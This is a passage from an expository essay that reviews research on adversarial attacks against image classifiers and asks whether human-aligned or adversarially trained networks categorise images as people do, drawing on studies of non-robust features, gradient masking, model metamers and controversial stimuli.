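The results fit Ponnock's suggestion that robustness depends on what a network has learned to detect. After training, the networks grouped lizards with other animals instead of with plants of the same colour, so the method had changed how they represented objects. But the human judgements reached the networks through a large vision model that had already learned a great deal from images and text, and some of the improvement may have come from that earlier learning instead of the judgements. The right comparison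 would be with networks trained on the same model's scores from before it was trained to match human judgements, much as Shrestha and colleagues used reversed and random regions for comparison.

The Decoder also reports that the trained networks estimated their own uncertainty more realistically, and that their confidence closely tracked people's response times. This could matter as much to a supervisor as the gain in accuracy, because a warden who hesitates over a picture would have some reason to expect the classifier's confidence to be low too.

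## How easily human-aligned and adversarially trained models can still be fooled

Fog and unfamiliar backgrounds occur by chance, but an attacker looks for the most damaging change. If a classifier relied only on what people rely on, that change would have to affect something people can see, and the warden might spot it. The third premise of the argument for human-like models includes this claim.

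The earlier arithmetic about the cat and the dog showed how 150,528 tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer, but not why training would produce a network so sensitive to them.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces models' sensitivity to tiny changes back to the training images. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can perceive it. Some of these patterns predict the label well in ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse what they indicate. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features.

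Their definition covers two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every image, within permitted limits, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

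Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each bird. Neck length averages +1 for herons and −1 for other birds, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pattern in the plumage, which people can't see, averages +0.2 for herons and −0.2 for other birds, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. An attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.3. If herons and other birds are equally common, and the measurements vary independently along bell curves, the classifier's accuracy is:

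| Measurements used | Without an attack (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neck length only | 84 | 76 |
| Faint pattern only | 98 | 16 |
| The most accurate mixture of both | 99 | 28 |

The pattern separates the two groups better than neck length does because it varies so little within each group, so the most accurate mixture gives it 20 times the weight. But the attack moves the average heron's pattern from 0.2 to −0.1, which is on the other birds' side of zero, while reducing the average neck length only from 1 to 0.7. The mixed classifier is the best possible one for birds that nobody has tampered with, so nothing went wrong in its training.

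Ilyas and colleagues used the small pictures of CIFAR-10 to test whether real photographs contain patterns like this. They altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then changed its label to the network's wrong answer. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The team then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

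When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent of the test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original collection. In a second version, every image in a category received the same wrong label, so all dogs were labelled cats. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right. This result is more striking because anything the network learned from a dog's visible shape would have led it to answer "cat". It must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

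They also built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on it in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they built the set from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends heavily on which patterns the training images contain. Networks trained on similar images also tend to learn similar non-robust features, which helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools others.

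Other researchers have questioned how much this account explains. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are as useful as claimed. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

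The location of non-robust features matters most for the argument about maps. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Training a network to rely on the object would remove features that lie in the background, but it might leave these. The faint pattern in the plumage, for example, is on the bird, so a network that relied on it could have a map that closely matches the human one. The harmonizer, which compares where the two maps are bright, would then penalise the network very little.

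Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't perceive, an explanation of its decisions can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Making the explanation look more human would only hide some of what the model uses, so they argue that the training has to change.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training changes it by replacing the ordinary loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

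minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the perturbation budget, f_θ the network with weights θ, and L the loss. The inner step searches for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and training alternates between the two. If the loss in the heron example were the share of errors, the classifier that uses neck length alone would minimise the loss under attack, because its 76 per cent accuracy is the best achievable there.

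That classifier is only 84 per cent accurate without an attack, compared with 99 per cent for the mixture. Adversarially trained networks usually show a similar loss of accuracy, although Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some settings a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

The example also suggests why adversarial training can produce human-looking maps without any human data. The mixed classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the faint pattern, while the adversarially trained classifier's gradient points along neck length, where herons visibly differ from other birds. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model with two bell-shaped groups.

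RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report these figures for four strong adversarially trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
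|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Even Swin-L, a vision transformer, misidentified more than a fifth of the photographs it had named correctly before the attack, which changed each pixel by an amount people would struggle to see. The test used 1,000 photographs, so the figures are accurate to within about three percentage points, but a stronger attack could fool the models more often. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were among the 24 ImageNet models ranked most robust to this kind of attack when Reznik and colleagues checked the leaderboard in February 2025, and newer models may have overtaken them.

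Larger networks and more data help, but probably not enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted the loss to formulas such as this one, which describes training images of perfect quality:

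loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which scaling cannot remove. The fitted curves imply that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent at a budget of 8/255. The team's best network reached 73.71 per cent under attack, a record at the time, and 93.68 per cent without one. They estimated that matching people by scaling alone would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

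To investigate the 90 per cent ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team tried to name what each image showed. They averaged about 64 per cent accuracy, and each did at least 21 per cent worse than on the same images before the attack. If people named all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

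The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as "invalid" because too few viewers (the three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could describe pictures) could recognise the original object with any confidence. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. It is doubtful whether the network was mistaken about these, since "horse" may no longer be the right label for a picture that looks like a dog.

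So attacks on a well-defended network sometimes have to change what people see, as defenders of human-like vision would hope. But in the other 1,902 images, 72 per cent of the network's failures, people could still recognise the original object and would have had little reason to expect a mistake. The study was small, its viewers were researchers who knew its purpose, and CIFAR-10's pictures are so tiny that altering a few pixels can erase an animal's head. The proportions could be quite different for full-sized photographs.

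### Where attacks on harmonized networks fall

Adversarial training tries to ensure that only a large change to an image can fool the model, but people may still miss a large change if it falls on an unimportant patch of background. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from the group behind the harmonizer, argues that a successful attack should also have to alter the features people use to recognise the object. If an attack had to distort a monkey's face to fool the network, it might confuse people too, or at least catch their attention.

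Researchers tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category and each with a ClickMe map showing which parts people consider important. For every network and photograph, software searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They measured a change's size by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so changing one value by 10 counts the same as changing 100 values by 1. They called the average size of these changes for a network its perturbation tolerance. They also calculated the rank correlation between each change and the photograph's ClickMe map, which is high if the biggest alterations fall on the parts people consider important.

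More accurate networks tolerated larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and tolerance. The most accurate network, a very large vision transformer that got 89.57 per cent of ImageNet right, had about the same tolerance as adversarially trained ResNet-50s, despite having no such training. But attacks on more accurate networks tended to match the ClickMe maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53. For the vision transformer, the match was −0.15, so the attacks fell mostly on the background. For MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98 per cent accuracy, it was 0.38.

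The researchers also harmonized 14 networks, which largely avoided the trade-off. Successful attacks on them required fairly large changes to the image, and these attacks matched the ClickMe maps better than attacks on any other network. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture almost untouched.

This is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that harmonized networks are hard to fool. The search fooled every network, including the harmonized ones, on every photograph. The size of the change needed is a better measure of vulnerability than this success rate, because the software could keep enlarging the change until the network gave a different answer. A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated an average change of 14.69, while an adversarially trained one tolerated 23.95. The harmonized network was 14 per cent more accurate on ImageNet, so a developer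 would have to choose between accuracy and tolerance.

The search also took only three steps for each size of change it tried, so it can miss smaller changes that would also work. The reported tolerances are therefore upper limits. Linsley and colleagues repeated the measurements on 100 networks and 100 photographs with a slower and stronger attack. The results correlated with the original ones at 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for the match with human maps. These correlations suggest that the broad trends are real, but they don't establish how small a change would fool a harmonized network.

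The location of the attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack software follows the network's gradients, which the harmonizer trains to match ClickMe maps, so its changes tend to fall where ClickMe players painted. The result shows that the training carried over to new photographs, but it is hardly an independent test of whether the network sees as people do. An attacker can also use a different kind of change. With a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, as on RobustBench, there is no reason to spare the background, because altering it doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change elsewhere.

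Most importantly, Linsley and colleagues didn't show the attacked pictures to people. They scored where the changes fell and inferred that people would be affected in the same way. But a change on a monkey's face can be as faint as a change on the leaves behind it. If the face still looks like a monkey's, the attack has fooled only the network, whatever its score. A 2025 version of the study, Feng, Linsley and colleagues' *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, again measures the size and location of the changes, and its abstract doesn't mention testing whether they mislead people. It also reports that adversarial training, like harmonization, improves both measures, though with some loss of accuracy. The small study by Bartoldson and colleagues did ask people to name attacked pictures, but its network was adversarially trained, not harmonized.

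### Other kinds of likeness to human vision

Harmonization is only one way to make a network more human-like, and a broader comparison gives little support to the idea that being more human-like generally protects a network against attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, compared the scores of 144 Brain-Score networks on 105 of its benchmarks with their accuracy under AutoAttack. Some of these benchmarks compare networks with brain activity and behaviour, while others, which Brain-Score calls "engineering", measure accuracy on difficult or distorted images. The attack budgets were small, at most 1/255, because the usual ones tend to reduce ordinary networks' accuracy to zero, which would have left little to compare.

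The table gives the share of the variation in attacked accuracy that each group's average score accounts for:

| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 (%) | Budget 0.5/255 (%) | Budget 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behaviour | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on difficult images | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

At the largest budget, none of the three relationships was distinguishable from chance. In an earlier version with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues found that brain scores accounted for up to 13 per cent, so the link weakened when they added more networks. A developer who picked the network with the most brain-like activity or the most human-like behaviour would learn almost nothing about how well it resists attack.

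Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness. Networks that relied more on shape than on texture tended to be more accurate under attack, as did networks whose activity resembled the brain's responses to natural textures. Hoak and colleagues conclude that training networks to do well on such benchmarks could make them more robust. The correlations can't establish this. With 105 benchmarks and three attack budgets, some strong correlations would appear by chance. The sample also included adversarially trained networks, and Geirhos and colleagues had already found that adversarial training increases a network's reliance on shape. Adversarial training could therefore have produced both the reliance on shape and the robustness, in which case training another network to rely on shape might not make it more robust.

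In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on another human-like trait. Spatial frequency describes how coarse or fine a pattern is. A heron's outline has low spatial frequencies, and the barbs of its feathers have high ones. People recognise objects mainly from a middle band, sometimes called the human channel, while networks depend too much on fine detail that is easy to disrupt.

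Earlier work had shown that training networks to match human brain activity makes them more resistant to attack. Shao and colleagues found that this training also shifts networks away from fine detail and towards both low frequencies and the human channel. To test whether this shift could explain the resistance, they gave networks the same preferences directly, by filtering the training images and by adding noise to particular bands. Resistance to attack did not improve in any condition, so the preferences alone are not enough to produce the robustness seen in brain-matched networks.

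Their result still supports one kind of likeness, since matching brain activity did help. But it also gives reason not to assume that a network will be robust because it has a single trait that people and robust networks share, and a human-looking map could be another such trait.

### Defences that seemed stronger than they were

Researchers have often overestimated the robustness of biologically inspired networks because of gradient masking. Most attacks use the gradient to decide how to change the picture. If a network's design makes the gradient noisy or close to zero, the attack may miss a small change that would fool the network, making the network appear more robust than it is.

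The VOne networks begin with a stage that imitates the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Their designers reported that this stage made them more robust. Hoak and colleagues had to leave all seven VOne networks out of their comparison because gradient masking or alteration prevented AutoAttack from running properly. They suggest that the earlier reports may have overestimated the networks' robustness. This is a reason to doubt the reports, but it doesn't show that the networks are weak, because the test couldn't be completed.

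A more recent defence was tested more fully. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier that processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It seemed to resist standard attacks well without any adversarial training. Its gradients were also strikingly human-looking. Changing a blank image to raise the classifier's score for "cat" produced cat-like features, whereas an ordinary network would probably produce something closer to meaningless noise. Adversarially trained networks have the same property, so this looked like good evidence that the defence worked.

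Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of the defense's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. They trained the classifier with the published code and first confirmed the earlier results under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. When they then used attacks adapted to the classifier's randomness and how it combines predictions, accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. They tested only 100 images from each collection, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

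Attacks need checking as well. A bug in the first version of this re-evaluation allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget, which exaggerated the classifier's weakness. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

Some of the successful adversarial changes looked meaningful, such as one that gave a cat faintly dog-like features, but others did not. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence called ME-Net also had human-aligned gradients but resisted attacks poorly. A network can have such gradients without being robust, although robust networks often have them.

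This matters for harmonized networks, whose gradients look human because researchers trained them to. The 2023 study tested them with the same quick search as every other network, and the classifier that fell to 11 per cent had also done well until researchers designed attacks specifically for it. Before relying on a harmonized network where someone might tamper with the pictures, a developer would need to commission attacks designed for that network, then show people the pictures that fooled it.

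## Whether adversarially trained models categorise images as people do

Adversarially trained networks have some of the properties that the argument for human-like vision requires. Their answers are harder to change, and their maps often look human. According to the third premise, they should also categorise pictures as people do, so a warden could foresee a network's answer by deciding what the picture shows. Several experiments have tested this by showing people pictures that researchers made using the networks.

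### Changing what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to calculate changes to photographs, then asked people what the altered photographs showed. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Like Linsley and colleagues, the researchers measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random speckle of size 30 or less doesn't stop people from recognising the object.

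Image changes of size 30 calculated on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. When the researchers used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular category, such as turning a dog into a crab, people chose that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the intended category, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

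So an adversarially trained network, unlike an ordinary one, can find changes that shift people's answers. But these changes are larger than those in most attacks. Moving every pixel value by 4/255, the usual budget on RobustBench, is a change of only about 6. Changes also had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as those of a second network trained in the same way. Many changes between those two sizes will fool the network but not the person supervising it.

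A network can pass this test and still classify many pictures differently from people. Suppose people call a bird a heron if its neck length, x₁, is above zero, and network A also uses the shade of the plumage, x₂, answering "heron" if x₁ + x₂ is above zero. Zero is the average for both measurements, so a short-necked bird of average shade might be at (−1, 0). The smallest change that alters A's answer for this bird increases both measurements equally, and A answers "heron" just past (−0.5, 0.5), at a size of 0.71. If the change continues in the same direction, people answer "heron" just past (0, 1), at a size of 1.41. People need twice as large a change as the network, as in the experiment. But for an unaltered bird at (−1, 2), which has a short neck and unusual plumage, A answers "heron" and people do not.

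### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

Researchers can look for changes that leave a network's answer the same, instead of changes that alter it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with "model metamers" in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The name comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people.

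To make a model metamer, the researchers gave a network a photograph and recorded the activity at one of its layers. They then repeatedly adjusted a picture of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. Each later layer depends only on the one before, so the activity in later layers matched as well, and the network gave both pictures the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should also be able to tell what the metamer shows.

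People mostly couldn't categorise metamers from ordinary networks correctly. Groups of about 20 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories. With metamers made from the last layers, they did little better than guessing, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Training a network on repainted images, which makes it rely more on shape, did not make its metamers easier for people to categorise.

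Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in every network tested. Training on random image changes of the same size did not, so the benefit came from training against an attacker. But people still recognised metamers from the last layers less well than ordinary photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance).

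Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances, meaning it ignores some differences between pictures that people and other networks respond to. Adversarial training seems to remove only some of these.

A network with such an invariance can label a picture "heron" when the warden sees nothing in it. That would be a baffling mistake, but a wildlife camera seldom takes pictures of pure noise. A more practical test would use pictures in which people can see an object.

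### Setting robust networks against each other

Reznik and colleagues ran such a test using controversial stimuli, images built so that two models confidently give them different labels. At least one model's label must therefore differ from any given person's. Earlier researchers had made these images by adjusting pixels directly, but when both models were adversarially trained, people often couldn't recognise anything in them.

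To avoid this, the team searched only among pictures that BigGAN could produce. BigGAN is an image generator trained on ImageNet, and it makes a picture from 128 numbers and a mixture of categories. For each stimulus, the researchers chose two networks and gave each a target category, for example "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. They then looked for the picture x with the lowest value of

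loss = −log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.33. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the search can't succeed by satisfying only one network.

The search tried 22 candidate pictures at a time, used the best of them to choose the next 22, and repeated this up to 500 times. It used only the networks' output probabilities, so gradient masking could not have distorted its results.

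The study used the four strong networks whose accuracy under attack appears in the earlier table: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They form six pairs. With eight categories, four of animals and four of vehicles, there were 56 ways to give the two networks in a pair different targets. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of pair and targets, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

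Sixty participants each judged 168 of the pictures, with no time limit, so that ten people judged each one. They chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers then measured how often each network agreed with them on the pictures made to target that network:

| Network | Agreement with participants (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 |
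| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 |

Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent agreement. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a participant's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous to judge. Yet the networks matched people only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time even on pictures where all ten people agreed, and 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of the time when participants said they were certain.

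A warden could be sure what one of these pictures showed, and have every colleague agree, yet do no better than chance at predicting which of the two labels a given network would assign.

Taking confidence into account changed little. Reznik and colleagues also measured whether a network favoured a category more strongly when people were more certain of it, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.10 and 0.15. The two transformers' scores were too low to distinguish from zero.

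### Whether the pictures were unfair to the networks

These results are less surprising given that the researchers chose pictures to which the two networks gave opposite answers. Each participant had to agree with exactly one of the two on every picture, so the four networks' scores had to average about 50 per cent, whatever people answered.

However, the design did not force all four scores to be close to 50. If one network had categorised pictures as people do, people would have chosen its answer in most of its disagreements with the other networks. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose answers followed one network's probabilities, with enough randomness to make them disagree with each other as often as real people do. Whichever network they used, its answers matched those of the simulated participants on 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the pictures that targeted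 it. The other three would then have averaged about 38 per cent. In the real experiment, no network had such a large lead over the others.

The simulation does not rule out that all four networks are nearly human but have different small flaws, which the search found. The bird example shows how this could happen. Suppose network B answers "heron" if x₁ − x₂ is above zero. A says "heron" and B says "not a heron" whenever x₂ is larger than the size of x₁, as it is for birds at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). People agree with A on the first bird and with B on the second. If these two kinds of bird are equally common, each network will agree with people on half of these pictures. But if birds are spread evenly in all directions around the average, each network will agree with people on three-quarters of all birds.

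Testing networks on pictures that did not target them better shows how general the mismatch is. When the researchers tested each of the four networks on pictures designed to make the other three disagree, agreement with people rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent. They also tested 17 other adversarially trained networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

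Much of the original mismatch was therefore specific to the network under attack, but a gap of 14 percentage points remained when the network was not targeted. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because at least two robust networks had disagreed about every picture in the experiment, and networks with similar training may share weaknesses. The experiment also did not measure how often a real camera takes pictures like these, which a warden would need to know.

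A person might also do badly on such a test, giving answers that nobody else would, if researchers could search for pictures that exploit that person's visual system. They can't, because the search would require detailed access to the person's brain or a huge number of their answers. Feather and colleagues doubt that peculiar invariances are unavoidable, since changes to a network's training or design can remove many of them. *MAME* describes a way to search for human metamers using people's own responses as feedback, which might eventually allow a fairer comparison. Even if individual people have such weaknesses, the 17 networks agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

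The experiments by Gaziv and Reznik also used different kinds of adversarial training. Gaziv's main network was trained against attacks that limited the total change to an image, while Reznik's four were trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Gaziv and colleagues also tested the second kind of network and found it much less effective at steering people towards a chosen category. Networks trained with a limit on total change might therefore do better on controversial stimuli, but Reznik and colleagues did not test any.

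### Why a small budget leaves most boundaries free

Adversarial training directly constrains how a network categorises only those pictures within the perturbation budget of a training photograph. With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, the farthest of these pictures is about 6 from the photograph, less than a twentieth of the typical distance to another photograph. Between two photographs of different categories, the network has to switch from one category to the other somewhere, and the training doesn't specify where.

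Networks A and B illustrate this freedom. Suppose all the herons in the training photographs are at (1, 0) and all the other birds are at (−1, 0). Both networks classify every photograph correctly. They also resist any attack with a total size of 0.5, because only a change of at least 0.71 can alter their answers. They are therefore equally good by the standard of adversarial training, which gives no reason to move either boundary. But they disagree about the birds at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which are 2 away from the nearest training photograph.

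This would explain why the 17 networks' accuracy under attack was not detectably related to their agreement with participants, although a comparison of only 17 networks could easily miss a modest relationship.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much lies outside the region where networks and people agree. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90 per cent confident that it showed, say, a cat. After doing this many times, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting pictures varied. One of their measures is

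d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give d = 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give d = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction.

For an ordinary network and the small pictures of CIFAR-10, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a category. The pictures the network classified as cats therefore varied in almost every way a picture can, while photographs of cats vary in only a few. Across 18 networks, d was lower for the more robust ones, but even for the most robust it was far above the figure for photographs. Their pictures began to match human perception only in the few categories where d came close to that figure.

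The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between networks and people, because people would confidently identify cats in sketches, paintings and slightly speckled photographs as well as in ordinary photographs. But this can hardly explain the whole difference, since people don't see cats in most random noise.

Harmonized networks might do better, but none of these experiments included one. Training with a human attention map that marked the heron's neck but not its plumage would penalise both A and B, which adversarial training can't tell apart from a network that uses only the neck. However, the harmonizer also constrains the network only on and around the training photographs. Testing harmonized networks on controversial stimuli would show whether the extra guidance still has an effect further away. Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as another candidate, since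 these classifiers' errors on distorted pictures already resemble people's.

### Ignoring changes that people notice

Training a network to ignore small changes to an image can also make it ignore changes that matter to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied images in which a small change alters what people see but not the network's classification. For example, changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 can turn it into a 5, but a robust network may still classify it as a 3.

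The team made such pictures from the digits in MNIST. An automated method matched a digit with a similar-looking example of a different digit, shifting or rotating the example slightly to fit, then changed the first picture to look more like the second, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then identified the digits in the altered pictures.

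When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), most viewers agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the automated pictures and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. The researchers gave the same pictures to a network whose designers had proved that, for at least 87 per cent of the test digits, no change within this limit could alter its correct answer. Its answers matched people's for 63 per cent of the automated pictures and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep giving the old answer even after the picture had become a different digit.

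Ordinary networks matched people's answers on these pictures more often than adversarially trained ones. When changes of up to 0.3 made people read a picture as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the new digit 33 per cent of the time, while an adversarially trained network never did. Training against larger changes generally made this problem worse.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no budget can avoid both kinds of error, because pixel distance between images is a poor measure of what matters to people. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of size 19 on the scale Gaziv later used. Random speckle of the same size was imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that doesn't may be vulnerable to changes people can't see.

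A limit of 0.4 per pixel is far larger than 4/255, and photographs differ from handwritten digits, so these percentages don't apply directly to the networks on RobustBench. But even a modest budget can be enough to erase a small object. Suppose a distant heron fills 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the water behind it by 0.15 in each of the 300 colour values. Erasing it takes a change of √300 × 0.15, or about 2.6, which is within the training budget of 3 for the adversarially trained network that worked best for Gaziv. Training that network on this photograph would mean teaching it to answer "heron" even after an attacker had removed the heron, so it would have to rely on the water.

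### When robustness increases reliance on the background

Adversarial training can encourage a network to use the background even when the object is large. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a model that computes a weighted sum of features. If θ is the list of weights and the attacker has a budget of ε, the worst possible squared error on an example is

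(|Y − X · θ| + ε‖θ‖)²,

where X is the list of features and Y the correct value. The term ε‖θ‖ is the most that the attacker can shift the model's output. How one calculates ‖θ‖ depends on the kind of budget. If the budget limits the total size of the change, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If it limits the change to each feature separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' sizes.

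Suppose a heron's bill and the water around it are equally good evidence of a heron in the training photographs. If a model relies only on the bill, with weights of (1, 0), an attacker who can change the features by a total Euclidean length of 0.8 can shift its output by 0.8. A model with weights of (0.5, 0.5) gives the same output on every training photograph, but the attacker must spread the change over both features and can shift the output by only 0.57. Adversarial training will therefore favour the model that also uses the water. If the attacker can instead change each feature by up to 0.8, the shift is 0.8 for both models, so using the water brings no advantage. A background feature can still help in this case if it varies on a larger scale than the object's own features, because the same change then disturbs it less.

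To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with a total budget and ten with a limit per pixel. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same category or from a random one. Switching from matching to random backgrounds reduced accuracy more than it did for an ordinary network in nine of the ten networks trained with a total budget and five of the ten trained with a limit per pixel. The largest effect was in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent.

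A second test used land birds and water birds, and 95 per cent of the training pictures showed the birds against their usual kind of background. When tested on birds against the wrong background, all ten networks trained with a limit on the total change to a picture lost more accuracy than the ordinary network, as did six of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel.

The adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They did not lose more than predicted on ImageNet-C, where fog or noise affects both the object and the background. This pattern fits the explanation, although ObjectNet also changes the viewing angle.

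These networks are small by current standards, and the effect was weaker and less consistent for the kind of training that RobustBench's ImageNet rankings favour. The effect still matters for the argument from maps, because Linsley and colleagues found the most human-like maps in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Nobody has reported whether that network relies more on backgrounds than an ordinary one. Until somebody checks, a warden who chose the network for its map could not assume it would recognise the heron in the dry field.

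## Shortcuts that explanations do not reveal

If a network recognises herons by the water around them, a feature importance map has a good chance of exposing this, because the water and the bird are in different parts of the picture. The best-known success of such maps involved a shortcut of this kind. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of things such as cars, trains and horses. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that statistically summarises small patches of a picture. Both were very good at recognising horses.

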